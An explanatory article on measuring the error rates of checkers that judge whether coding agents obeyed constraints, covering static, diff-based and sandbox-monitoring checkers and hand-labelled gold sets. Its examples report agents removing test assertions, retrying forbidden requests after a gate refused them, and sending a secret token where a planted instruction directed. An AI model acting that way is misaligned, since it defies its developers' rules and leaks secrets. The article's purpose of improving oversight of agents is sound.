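# Estimating the error rates of automated constraint checkers for coding-agent output

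## What a constraint checker decides and how its errors are counted

A constraint checker is a program that decides, from recorded evidence, whether a coding agent obeyed a stated constraint. Coding agents are systems that use a language model to edit a software repository, run commands and submit the result. Developers tell them what to build and also how to work, such as which package manager to use, which directory to leave alone, or not to contact outside hosts. Many projects keep these instructions in a file for agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 GitHub repositories that have one. Reading every run by hand would take far too long, so researchers run checkers and publish the share of cases that the checkers flag. That share can be wrong because a checker can miss real violations and can flag work that broke no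 constraint. A published violation rate is hard to interpret without some idea of how often each error happens.

### From a run to a verdict

An agent might receive a bug report with the constraint "add no new dependency". A dependency is an outside library that a project needs, and the project lists its dependencies in a manifest file, such as requirements.txt for Python or package.json for JavaScript. The agent reads the code, edits some files, perhaps installs a library to try an idea, runs the tests and commits its work. This single attempt is called a run. It leaves behind the final files and a log of commands, and the repository's earlier state remains available for comparison. A checker takes some of this evidence and returns a verdict.

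The evidence a checker reads limits what it can decide. The final manifest may list the library `requests`, but it does not show whether the agent added it. Comparing the manifests from before and after the run does. If the agent installed a library, used it and removed it before committing, the two manifests are the same and only the command log shows the installation. Whether this breaks the constraint depends on what the constraint's author meant, and someone has to decide that before anyone can count errors.

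*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) sorts checkers along these lines. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, turns 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into small programs that run without calling a language model. Of these, 684 read only the final files or the commit message, for example to check that the message's first line has at most 71 characters. Another 66 compare two states of the repository. A rule that every bug fix needs a regression test requires this comparison, because a test that passes after the fix proves little if it also passed before. The remaining 73 read the record of the agent's actions, since two runs can end in byte-identical patches when only one of them followed the required procedure. Among runs that solved their task, 50.3% of the violations happened during execution, where inspecting the final patch would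 have missed them.

A checker can also check actions as they happen. *YUL* (2026) describes a coding-agent extension that intercepts each write to a manifest before it reaches the disk. The extension looks up the latest release of every listed library and blocks the write if a library is out of date or does not exist. This rule concerns stale dependencies, but a checker for new dependencies could intercept writes at the same point.

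Each SWE-CC checker has two parts. The precondition selects the items the rule applies to, such as the commits the agent made, the files it changed or the commands it ran. The post-condition then marks each selected item as satisfied, violated or undetermined. If the precondition selects nothing, the rule is inapplicable to that run.

The split between precondition and post-condition sets the denominator of every rate that follows. The written guide for SWE-CC's checkers gives the example of "do not force-push" (a force-push overwrites the history of a shared repository). The precondition should select every push, and the post-condition should look for the force flag. If the precondition selected only force-pushes, the checker could never record a compliant push. The right choice is less obvious for the dependency rule, which could apply to every run or only to runs that changed a manifest.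 The violations are the same either way, but they make up a much larger share of the second group. A faulty precondition also causes errors. One that is too narrow marks real violations as "inapplicable", and one that is too broad makes the checker flag work that the rule never covered.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine 1,000 runs under the dependency rule, with the rule applicable to all of them. In 20 runs the agent really added a dependency. Suppose the checker catches 90% of real violations and correctly leaves 95% of compliant runs alone. Crossing the truth with the verdict gives a two-by-two table:

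| | Real violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 18 hits | 49 false alarms | 67 |
| **No flag** | 2 misses | 931 correct passes | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The standard terms come from medical testing. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, define sensitivity as the probability of a positive result in a person who has the condition, and specificity as the probability of a negative result in a person who does not. For a checker the condition is a violation. This gives four quantities, each a ratio of two cells or totals in the table:

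- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real violations that the checker flags: 18 of 20, or 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of compliant cases that it does not flag: 931 of 980, or 0.95. One minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate, here 0.05.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real violations: 18 of 67, or 27%.
- Prevalence is the share of applicable cases in which the agent really broke the constraint: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

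The checker flags 67 runs, so a study that simply counts flags reports a violation rate of 6.7% where the truth is 2%. Nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. This happens although both error rates look respectable, because the 5% false-alarm rate acts on 980 runs and the 90% sensitivity on only 20. Writing *p* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

reported rate = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

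precision = (*p* × *Se*) / reported rate = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

An agent that never broke the rule would still have a reported violation rate of 5%. With accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, one can solve the first equation for *p* and recover the 2%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If 200 of the 1,000 runs had been violations, the same checker would have produced 180 hits and 40 false alarms, for a precision of 82% and a reported rate of 22%, close to the true 20%. Precision measured on one set of runs is therefore a poor guide to precision on another set in which violations are rarer. Sensitivity and specificity transfer better, though they can also change if the new violations are harder to recognise.

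Low prevalence is a realistic worry for this constraint. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) by five coding agents and found that only 345, or 1.3%, added a new dependency. This is a base rate for the behaviour, since the study did not test obedience to any rule. Agents told not to add dependencies might add them even less often. On those pull requests, the imaginary checker would raise about 1,630 flags, of which about 310 would be correct, a precision of 19%. The base rate also varied by language, from 0.1% of pull requests in TypeScript to 6.1% in C#. With the same error rates, the checker's precision would be about 2% for TypeScript and 54% for C#.

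Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading when violations are rare. The checker in the 1,000-run example has an accuracy of 94.9%, but a program that never flags anything would score 98%, because only 20 of the runs break the constraint.

### What counts as one case

The table above counts runs. It could equally count files, lines, individual dependencies, or pairs of one rule and one run, and each choice would give different error rates.

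Counts by pull request and by dependency can differ widely. In Twist and Zhang's data, the 345 pull requests that added dependencies added 2,128 in total, largely because a few set up entire new projects. In TypeScript, 9 pull requests added 95 dependencies. Suppose one of the 9 added 50 of the 95, and a checker missed it but caught everything else. The checker's sensitivity would be 8 out of 9, or 89%, by pull request, and 45 out of 95, or 47%, by dependency. Specificity depends just as much on the unit. If a checker raises one false alarm in a compliant run that touched 400 lines, the whole run counts as a false alarm, but by line the checker was right 399 times out of 400. Counting by line tends to make specificity look excellent simply because there are so many compliant lines.

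Published results mix these units. Sharma's ContextCov uses a language model to turn instruction files into executable checks. Sharma ran the checks over 723 repositories and reports the same flags as more than 500,000 violations, as 24% of checks with at least one violation, and as 81% of repositories with at least one. Dang and colleagues mostly count rule-in-run pairs. A run in SWE-CC triggers about 22 rules, so the benchmark's 8,000 runs yield roughly 180,000 pairs. These pairs are not independent observations, since all the pairs from one run share an agent and a task.

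The definition of a single violation needs the same care. Twist and Zhang were studying what agents choose, so they reasonably ignored lock files, which list every library that ends up in a project, including those that other libraries pull in. Under a security rule, though, one line in a manifest that brings in forty further packages might count as forty-one additions. If the checker and the people who label the runs count differently, the table will record those differences as errors. It is best to fix the unit and the definition before anybody labels a run, partly because anyone who picks the unit afterwards can pick the one that gives the most flattering results.

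### When the checker gives no verdict

A two-by-two table has no cell for cases where the checker declines to answer. Checkers abstain for two reasons, which need different treatment.

Sometimes a rule does not apply, such as a rule about deprecating functions in a run that deprecated none. SWE-CC's tasks are all bug fixes, and 304 of its 823 rules never applied in any of the 8,000 runs. These cases should be left out of the table, because counting them as passes would credit agents for work they never did. However, leaving them out can give a less complete submission a higher score. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no description triggers 6 rules and passes all 6, for 100% compliance, while a fuller submission with a description and a release note triggers 24 and passes 23, for 96%. They therefore publish the share of rules triggered beside the share obeyed.

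In other cases the rule does apply but the evidence is missing. Some rules in SWE-CC's "code and quality" category can be checked only with a type checker or a test run in the full project environment, and the stored runs don't include those results. In the runs that used one of the study's two agent frameworks and left the agents to find the rules themselves, rules in this category applied 5,385 times, and the checkers could grade 1,453 of those cases (27%). For rules about tests, they could grade 64%.

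The reported compliance rate depends on how these withheld verdicts are counted. The paper's formula divides the rules passed by the rules triggered, but the text beside it excludes withheld rules. The published numbers match the text. Compliance in "code and quality" was 41.1%, but checkers graded only 27% of the triggered rules, so the rate could not have exceeded 27% with all triggered rules in the denominator. The 41.1% therefore covers only about a quarter of the relevant cases. Compliance across all of them would be about 84% if agents had obeyed the rule in every withheld case and about 11% if they had broken it in every one, and the graded cases do not show where in that range the true rate lies. The paper's overall results also vary with the counting method. Agents left to find the rules themselves violated 43.1% of applicable rules when withheld verdicts are omitted. When withheld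 verdicts stay in the denominator, they violated 7.7 of 22.6 triggered rules per run, or 34.1%, though this count covers only the runs that solved their task.

Abstentions distort a checker's error rates in much the same way. Suppose that of the 20 real violations in the earlier example, the checker flags 14, passes 1 and gives no verdict on 5. Its sensitivity is 14 out of 20, or 70%, but dropping the 5 abstentions raises it to 14 out of 15, or 93%. In medicine, Stahlmann and colleagues report that 40% of studies of one type of heart scan excluded such results, and they warn that accuracy may come out too high when the excluded patients are the unclear cases. The effect depends on why the result is missing. If a log went missing because a disk filled up, dropping the run does little harm. But if an agent left a file so broken that the checker could not parse it, that agent may well have broken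 other rules too, in which case the dropped runs contain more violations than the ones that remain.

The usual remedy is to give the table a third row for indeterminate results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends showing positive, indeterminate and negative results separately for people with and without the condition. It also recommends a calculation that counts every indeterminate result as an error, either a miss if the condition was present or a false alarm if it was not. Stahlmann and colleagues cite work showing that this calculation also gives substantially biased estimates. It is still useful as a lower bound on accuracy, and a study of a checker would do well to report it next to the figure for graded cases, along with the number of cases that had no verdict.

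### Figures that are not error rates

Many papers on checkers report something other than error rates as a sign of quality. The March 2026 version of ContextCov reports 99.997% syntax validity for its generated checks, meaning that 34,373 of 34,374 programs parsed without a syntax error. This doesn't show that the checks are accurate, since a program that returns "no violation" for every input can also parse. That version of the paper gives neither a sensitivity nor a specificity, and the 500,000 violations it reports are, strictly speaking, flags. They come from scans of whole repositories, where nobody could tell which code an agent had written.

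Some of them are probably false alarms, because Sharma chose to read ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, "use pnpm" (a JavaScript package manager) blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project, even if the developer had only one directory in mind. He argues that a developer can override a false alarm, while a missed violation goes unnoticed. That may justify strict readings in a tool that blocks agents' actions, but they are a problem in a tool that measures how often agents misbehave, because every false alarm counts toward the violation rate. Checking a random sample of the flags by hand would show their precision, the share that are correct. It would not show sensitivity, because a sample of flags contains no missed violations.

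Passing tests is weak evidence too. Each SWE-CC checker was tested on small invented cases, usually one that obeys the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it does not apply. According to the SWE-CC guide, such tests only show how the checker's writer read the rule, and a checker that confidently grades the wrong thing would also pass them. Human auditors estimated that 87% of the checkers correctly encode their rule, but they were judging the programs, so their estimate does not show how often the checkers' verdicts on real runs are wrong.

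Agreement with a human reader comes closer to measuring a checker's error rates, but it doesn't show what share of violations the checker catches (its sensitivity). The Django project asks for commit subject lines in the past tense, and SWE-CC's checker for this rule looks for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a reader on 3,647 of 3,661 commits, or 99.6%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the checker missed a violation because it accepted the word "Fixed" in the ticket prefix although the description after it was in the imperative. Those 13 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99% if 1,300 commits had broken the rule, but only 50% if 26 had.

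## How static-analysis, diff-based and sandbox-monitoring checkers go wrong

A checker written as ordinary code gives the same verdict every time it reads the same run, so its mistakes repeat. For example, SWE-CC's checker for past-tense commit messages mistakenly accepted the "Fixed" in a ticket prefix 13 times. Most checker errors occur because the code, repository or log has a feature that the checker's writer did not allow for, and they recur wherever that feature appears. Which features cause errors depends mostly on the evidence the checker reads.

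### Searching code for patterns

A static-analysis checker reads code without running it. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps: the analyser converts the source files into a form that is easier to search, and then each rule, a small program, searches that form for a particular pattern. The form is often a syntax tree, in which files contain functions, functions contain statements and statements contain calls. A checker for "do not import `requests`" would look in the tree for import statements that name the library. This works better than searching the raw text, because a comment that mentions `requests` does not appear in the tree as an import. However, in 36 of SWE-CC's 8,000 runs, the checkers that needed a syntax tree gave no verdict because the agent left a file that Python could not parse.

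Cui and colleagues studied 350 errors that developers had confirmed and fixed in three Java analysers, PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube. In 101 of them (29%), the analyser did not handle a language feature or library that the program used. An analyser with such a gap can miss a forbidden call inside a construct it does not understand, or raise a false alarm because it does not recognise a required check there. In another 21 cases, the rule itself was wrong. For example, a PMD rule against managing threads directly wrongly included `Runnable`, a type that only describes a task to run. In nine more, the rule was sound but the analyser's code did not match it.

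Many project rules ask for something that no short program can decide. Dang and colleagues classify 529 of SWE-CC's 823 checkers as approximate for this reason. An approximate checker tests for a visible trace of the property that the rule asks for, and it goes wrong when the trace and the property come apart. They give an example of each of five techniques:

| Technique | Rule | What the checker tests | Error it makes |
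|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Django: write commit subjects in the past tense | The leading verb ends in "-ed" or is on a list of irregular forms | False alarm on a past form missing from the list |
| Text pattern | Astropy: "astropy" is the package, "Astropy" the project | Each mention uses one of the two spellings | Miss when a sentence uses the wrong one |
| Code structure | scikit-learn: estimators (classes that learn from data) inherit from `BaseEstimator` | Any new class with a `fit` method counts as an estimator | False alarm on other classes with a `fit` method |
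| File location | Matplotlib: code taken from elsewhere carries a compatible licence | Any new file under `extern/` counts as such code | Miss when the code sits in another folder |
| Co-change | scikit-learn: list deprecated functions in the API reference | A deprecation comes with some edit to the reference list | Miss when the edit adds the wrong name |

Each approximate checker has a note in its code identifying the trace and the direction in which the checker can err. Readers can then at least tell whether to expect a violation rate that is too high or too low.

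Dang and colleagues also recalculated compliance using only the 294 exact checkers, which decide their rule directly. The rates moved by at most 4.7 percentage points, but that was enough to change the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked last of four models when all checkers were counted and second when only the exact ones were, in the runs where agents used the simpler of the two frameworks and had to find the rules themselves. The change in order is a reason to be careful with gaps of two or three points between models, but it does not prove that the approximate checkers are wrong, because the exact ones cover different rules.

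### Following data through a program

Some constraints restrict where a value can go, such as "never write a password to the log". A checker cannot enforce this by looking at the logging call alone, because the variable in that call may have received its value several functions earlier. Data-flow analysis tries to trace the value through the program. The rule's author lists the places where sensitive or untrusted values enter (sources), the operations they must not reach (sinks) and the functions that make a value safe. The analyser then works out how values could move through the program and reports each path from a source to a sink that does not pass through any of the listed safe functions. It misses violations if the author omits a source or sink, and raises false alarms if the author omits a safe function.

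In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) examined the false alarms of CodeQL, an analyser whose rules are queries that anyone can read and edit. They ran its extended set of Java security queries on 167 known-vulnerable versions of 110 open-source projects. They then sampled 50 false alarms from each of the ten queries that had raised the most, and read the surrounding code.

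The most common cause, in 36.6% of the 500 cases, was a safeguard in the code that the query did not recognise. In the Apache Jena database, for example, CodeQL reported that a name from a web request reached a function that deletes files. But the code first looked the name up in a register of known datasets and placed it inside a fixed directory, so an outsider could not choose an arbitrary file to delete. In 29.4% of cases, the query flagged code that an attacker could not reach, such as tests or offline tools. In 27.6%, the query did not account for who controlled the value or who could see the output. One flagged operation in Apache Kylin copied a file to a location that depended on the request, but only administrators could make that request.

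In 25 of the other 32 cases, CodeQL warned that a program might never release a lock, although the code released it on every exit. In the remaining 7, the value reached an operation that the query wrongly treated as dangerous.

In most of the 500 cases, CodeQL had found the pattern its query describes, but the flag was wrong because the pattern was harmless there. A constraint may forbid a pattern even where it is harmless. One false alarm came from an evaluation tool in Apache Tika that builds a database command by joining strings, which is not a vulnerability because no outsider can supply the strings. If a developer had told an agent to "build database commands only with placeholders", the same line would be a real violation. An analyser's false-alarm rate for vulnerabilities therefore can't be assumed to hold for a constraint that uses the same query.

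The percentages also come from a sample of 50 cases per query, which is far from the mix a developer would see. The query for untrusted text in logs raised 11,613 of the 19,456 false alarms (60%) but supplied only 10% of the sample. The most common cause of its false alarms was an operation that only authorised people could trigger, so this cause probably accounts for a larger share of CodeQL's false alarms than of the sample.

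Sajadi and colleagues then rewrote the queries to recognise the harmless patterns they had found. The new queries removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false alarms (82%), but only 3,158 of 20,000 (16%) across the wider set of results. Much of the evidence for harmlessness, such as the name of a permission-checking function, applied to only one project. The new queries also lost 7 of the 56 correct reports. Anyone who adjusts a checker after reading its errors can expect something similar on a smaller scale, so the error rates should come from runs not used in the adjustment.

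### How often two analysers were wrong

Few studies compare an analyser's verdicts with a full set of human labels on code written by a language model. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) does so for CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used analyser. The study used 108 Python tasks, each designed to elicit one particular security weakness. GPT-4o wrote 10 solutions to each task, criticising and revising its own code. One reviewer labelled all 1,080 solutions for whether they contained the task's target weakness. A second reviewer independently labelled one solution per task, and the two agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

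The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the solutions. The analysers did much worse than the reviewers' agreement might lead one to hope. The specificities below follow by arithmetic from the shares that the paper reports:

| | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 | about 0.89 |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 | about 0.69 |
| Flagged by both | 0.30 | 0.76 | about 0.94 |

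CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable solutions. Semgrep caught more of them, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. Accepting a flag from either tool would have caught about 58% of the vulnerable solutions, hardly more than Semgrep alone, because Semgrep had already flagged most of what CodeQL found.

Semgrep nevertheless passed 60% of the solutions as secure, close to the true figure of 61%, because roughly 190 misses and 200 false alarms cancelled out. This match depended on how common the weaknesses were. If only 2% of the solutions had been vulnerable, a tool with the same error rates would have flagged about 32% of all solutions.

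The paper reports that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's agreed with the human labels, but its figures for recall, precision and prevalence imply about 68% and 63%. The recall and precision figures are probably more reliable, because they fit the reported shares of flagged solutions.

These are still results for short programs. The ten solutions to each task are also likely to resemble one another, so the sample carries less information than 1,080 unrelated programs would. The labels cover only the target weakness, so if an analyser flagged some other problem in a solution, nobody checked whether that warning was correct.

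On real projects, CodeQL's recall may be lower still. Sajadi and colleagues' data contained 81 known vulnerabilities of the types their ten queries cover, and CodeQL found 7 of them (8.6%). The comparison is loose because the language differs and the ten queries were the ones with the most false alarms. Published evaluations do little to resolve this uncertainty. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 static security analysers in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* and concluded that researchers had tested them on custom benchmarks too small for a robust assessment.

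A constraint such as "do not import `requests`" is far easier to check than the absence of a security hole, so a good checker for it should have much lower error rates than these. For constraints about security or handling private data, it is more realistic to start by assuming a recall between a third and a half than one near 100%.

In static analysis, misses are harder to observe than false alarms, because a false alarm identifies a file and line that someone can check, while a miss stays hidden until someone finds the problem by other means. The collection of fixed errors that Cui and colleagues studied contains 270 false alarms and 80 misses, and for SonarQube the counts are 100 and 3. Those counts reflect what users noticed and reported. When the researchers searched for new errors with a systematic test method, 12 of the 14 they found were misses.

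### Comparing the repository before and after

A diff-based checker compares two states of the repository, usually the one the agent received (the base) and the one it submitted (the head). For a rule such as "add no new dependency", the checker looks for violations in the difference itself. For many other rules, the comparison separates the agent's work from code that was already there. Sharma's repository scans had no base, so they could not distinguish the two.

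A diff-based checker's choice of base version can cause both false positives and false negatives. Suppose an agent starts from Monday's version of a project, a colleague adds a library to the main branch on Tuesday, and the agent merges the main branch into its own before submitting. A checker that compares the submission with Monday's version will attribute the colleague's library to the agent. If the checker instead uses a base taken after the agent's first commit, it will treat everything in that commit as existing code and miss any violation there. Experiments that start every run from a frozen copy avoid picking up colleagues' changes, but they often run a setup script that installs packages or edits configuration files, so the base should be the state after the script finishes.

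Diff-based checkers can mistake moved code for new code because Git does not record that a file moved. It infers this from the content. By default, Git reports a rename when a deleted file and an added file are at least 50% similar. If an agent moves a file containing 12 old calls to a forbidden function and changes little else, Git detects the rename and the calls still count as old code. If the agent also rewrites most of the file, Git reports one deleted file and one new one, and every forbidden call that survived the rewrite counts as an addition. The same happens when an agent moves a single function between files, since Git matches whole files. A checker could avoid these false alarms by ignoring moved files, but it would then miss new violations inside them.

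Generated files cause a similar problem. A single install command can change thousands of lines in a lock file, and a test run can rewrite stored outputs. A rule that limits the size of a change would then flag an agent that wrote only ten lines itself. In SWE-CC, some agents left build output in their patches, where it clashed with the files that the benchmark adds for testing. Checkers often exclude generated files by name or folder. This removes many false alarms but misses any real violation in the excluded files, and it does not settle whether the constraint's author would object to the generated change.

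Even with the right base and a clean diff, the checker has to decide how much of the surrounding code an agent is responsible for. Each SWE-CC checker declares one of three ownership modes:

- *Created* is for rules that ask whether the agent produced something at all, such as a release note.
- *Touched* is for formatting rules and covers only the lines that the agent changed.
- *Enclosing* is for consistency rules. An agent that edits a function becomes responsible for keeping the function's documentation in step with it, but not for the style of text that it did not write.

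Each mode suits some rules and gives wrong answers on others. If functions are limited to 50 lines, an agent that adds three lines to a 49-line function breaks the limit, but a checker limited to touched lines would miss the violation because no single changed line is at fault. The same mode is too strict when an agent corrects a spelling mistake in a line that was already too long, because the whole line now counts as the agent's. With the enclosing mode, a checker could attribute a forbidden call at the bottom of a long function to an agent that only changed the top, even though someone else wrote the call. The people who label the runs need to apply the same ownership mode as the checker.

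For rules that name a standard tool, such as the Python formatter Black, SWE-CC's checkers run the tool on the base and on the head and score the difference. If a checker compares only the number of warnings, it misses a new problem when the agent has also fixed an old one. If it matches warnings by line number, one line inserted at the top of a file makes every old warning below it look new. Matching warnings by their type and the code they point to is safer.

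A diff can also be poor evidence of what a change did. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a file of written rules affected how four coding agents behaved on tasks in small repositories. One of the study's checkers screened for three signs of test tampering. One sign was the removal of assertion lines, which state what a test expects, from existing test files. The checker flagged this in 45 of 504 steps, in which the agents had removed 101 such lines. But the tasks asked for new tests, and the agents edited test files in 445 of the steps. A line-by-line diff shows an edited line as one removal and one addition, so any number of the 45 flags could be ordinary edits. The other two signs, a marker that makes the test runner skip a test and a new version of the tests that passes although the original tests fail, never appeared.

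As with static analysis, a reader can usually recognise a diff-based false alarm by looking up who wrote the flagged line. Misses are harder to find because the checker often records them as "inapplicable". Documentation is SWE-CC's largest category, with 224 rules. These rules applied in only 5% to 7% of the cases where they could have, because the agents rarely edited documentation. Dang and colleagues intended that result, but an ownership mode that was too narrow by mistake would have produced the same low number, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the compliance rate.

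### Recording what the agent did

A monitoring checker reads a log of events from the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent works. The log may be the agent program's transcript of commands and file edits, the operating system's record of files opened and processes started, or a network filter's list of connections. The checker picks out the events the constraint covers and checks whether the constraint allows them.

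If an agent runs a package installer, the transcript shows the command and whatever the installer printed, but it may not show which hosts the installer contacted or which other programs it started. An operating-system record can show those connections and programs, but may not show the reason for them. Checking constraints on how an agent works often requires both logs.

The cause of an event can also be unclear. A sandbox's network log may contain the agent program's calls to its model provider, an installer's downloads and requests from the project's own tests. Under the rule "do not contact outside hosts", the calls to the model provider are plainly not violations. The test requests are more debatable, because the agent started the tests but did not write them. If the monitor records which process started each other process, a checker can trace each connection back to a command. Without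 that record, the checker has to either count all of the test traffic and raise false alarms, or count none of it and possibly miss violations.

Checkers also miss violations when they rely on a log that records only successful actions. In Dhuri's study, three of the agents worked on tasks that included a boundary, such as a web address they were told not to use or an administrative command that would destroy data. All of the addresses belonged to a mock service inside the sandbox, and Dhuri scored violations from that service's request log. In some runs, a filter that Dhuri calls the gate refused forbidden requests before they reached the service, so the log did not record them.

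The plan was to run the agents both with and without the gate. Because of an error in the run script, the agents with no rules file and those with the real one were tested on the web boundaries only with the gate in place, so their violation rate in the service log could only be zero. Dhuri noticed this on 12 November 2026, more than two weeks after the runs and a day after computing the results. The scoring program had never counted the gate's own log, which recorded that agents had attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate.

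Those five cases are misses if the constraint forbids trying to reach the address, and the service log then had a sensitivity of 0 out of 5. If the constraint forbids only reaching it, the log was correct, because no request got through. Researchers studying how agents behave will usually need to count attempts, while those studying whether a safeguard works also need to count effects. Attempts and effects can differ even without a gate. In a third group of runs, which had no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in 3 of those 7.

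Blocking also affects what the agent does next. In one run the agent kept trying after the gate's first refusal and sent seven forbidden requests, so the 11 blocked requests came from only 5 runs. A count of requests would give that run more weight than the other four combined. The gate also logged only the address and type of each request, not its content. Its log could therefore show that an agent had sent something to the address where a planted instruction told agents to send a secret token, but not whether the token was included. Without the gate, agents sent a request to that address in 3 of 15 runs, and the request included the token in two of those three.

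Monitoring checkers raise false alarms when they mistake a mention of something for an action. Dhuri kept the hidden tests where the agents' user account could not read them, and screened every transcript and diff for their file paths as a precaution. The screen flagged 6 of 807 step records, but the agent had not read the hidden tests in any of them. In three, the agent had named its own test `test_step3`. In the other three, it had listed the running processes, which included the experiment's own command lines. Anyone who counted the flags without checking them would have concluded that agents looked for the answers in 0.7% of steps.

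All six of this screen's flags were false positives, so its precision was 0 out of 6, though its specificity was above 99%. Its sensitivity is unknown because there were no real reads for it to catch. Checking a record of the files actually opened would have avoided mistaking a mention of a file's name for a read. A transcript search for `git push --force` can likewise flag an agent that only wrote "never run `git push --force`" in a document.

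Coverage may also vary between agents, because each agent program writes its transcript in its own format. Dhuri tried to check whether agents ran the tests before declaring a task finished. The study's parser could read the commands from Claude Code and Codex CLI, which had run the tests in all 288 steps. Gemini CLI's output gave the number of tool calls but not the commands, and the parser did not read the part of OpenCode's output that contained the commands, so the remaining 216 steps had no verdict.

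That is the right outcome when evidence is missing, but other measures in the study show how easily missing data can be mistaken for a result. The parser recorded zero files read in every Claude Code step. For Codex CLI, it marked the rules file as read in every step, including 36 in which no such file existed. Dhuri recognised that the Codex CLI measure was worthless and left it out. Even a correctly recorded event may be misleading. Claude Code opened the rules file with an explicit command in 23 of 60 steps, but the program loads that file automatically, so the agent had the rules in the other steps as well. If a constraint required agents to read the file first, a checker that looked for the command would have raised 37 false alarms.

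Some monitoring checkers can record violations but never compliance. SymPy, a Python mathematics library, has a rule that contributors should run tests through its own wrapper instead of calling pytest directly. SWE-CC's checker for this rule selects only direct calls to pytest, so when an agent obeys the rule, it is marked "inapplicable". Nine SWE-CC checkers work this way. Every case they grade is a violation, so even if all their flags are correct, including them in an average makes agents look less compliant than they were.

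Misses are hardest to detect in sandbox monitoring, because an unrecorded event may leave nothing to inspect. A violation that a static analyser misses is still in the code, where a reader can find it, and a diff can be recomputed from a better base. But a sandbox log with no violations looks the same whether the agent complied or the monitoring covered the wrong place. Dhuri could recover the blocked requests only because a second component had recorded them independently.

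## Labelling agent runs by hand to make a gold set

A checker's output doesn't show which violations it missed, so to count them, people have to decide for themselves which runs broke the constraint. The runs they label by a written procedure form a gold set. Comparing the checker's verdicts with these labels fills in the two-by-two table. People also mislabel runs, and when violations are rare, a few wrong labels can make a perfect checker look poor.

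### Deciding what counts as a violation

The first step is to write the failure condition, which states what the evidence must show for a run to count as a violation. Dang and colleagues applied this step strictly when they chose rules for SWE-CC. The annotator had to name the file, diff or output that would show whether a rule had been broken, then describe in writing what failure would look like. If that description needed a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate", the rule was too subjective to include.

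Even a seemingly clear rule such as "add no new dependency" needs instructions that specify whether a library counts if the agent installed and then removed it, if it appears only in the lock file, or if the agent moved it from the project's development tools to its main requirements. Short examples help. SWE-CC supplies five for Django's rule that commit subjects use the past tense and end with a period, including one that breaks only the tense requirement and one that breaks only the punctuation requirement. The text around a rule can also determine whether it is mandatory. Django and SymPy set almost the same limit on commit-message length, but SWE-CC treats it as mandatory only in SymPy, because Django's documentation allows exceptions.

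The next step is to decide what each label covers. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how much of an agent's written instructions a set of test runs exercises, uses one label for each pair of a constraint and a run. The labeller decides whether the constraint applied before deciding whether the agent obeyed it, so a run in which the constraint never applied is not counted as a pass. It also helps to record where the evidence is. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, experts noted where the evidence was and wrote a short reason for each label, which gave them something specific to discuss when they disagreed.

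Labellers should have at least as much evidence as the checker, and preferably more. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two language models re-examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. When the researchers withheld the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of wrongly failed runs detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

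A small trial shows whether the labelling instructions work. In *Skill Coverage*, two people independently label a sample before any automated judge does, to check whether they agree. Disagreements often expose gaps in the wording of the instructions. If the wording changes, the trial runs need new labels before they can join the gold set.

### Keeping the labellers independent

Labellers should not see the checker's verdict, because it is easier to confirm an answer than to work one out. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, audited programs that search agents' logs for behaviours such as re-checking a calculation. Their single reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed those on 67 of 90 logs in one step. Many of those labels may have been right, but we cannot tell from this design whether the reviewer judged them independently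 or deferred to them.

Having a language model draft the labels creates a similar problem. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents to annotate, with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence, and two people then reviewed each failed run independently. The drafts made the job manageable, but both reviewers started from the same draft, so some of their agreement may have come from it. Both could also easily overlook an event that the model had overlooked, which is a serious weakness in a gold set meant to reveal misses.

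Labellers should also not know which experimental arm a run belongs to. An arm is the group of runs that received a particular treatment, such as a rules file. Someone who expects the file to help may judge borderline runs more leniently when it is present. For one comparison, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of agent failures, shuffled 60 episodes from before and after a change to the agent and never showed the annotator which version had produced each one. Hiding the arm takes more work with coding agents, because their transcripts may name the model or show it opening the rules file, but it is worth doing. One of Dhuri's checkers had raised 11 flags in one arm and 6 in another, the direction he had predicted, before a blind review judged all 31 of its flags to be false alarms.

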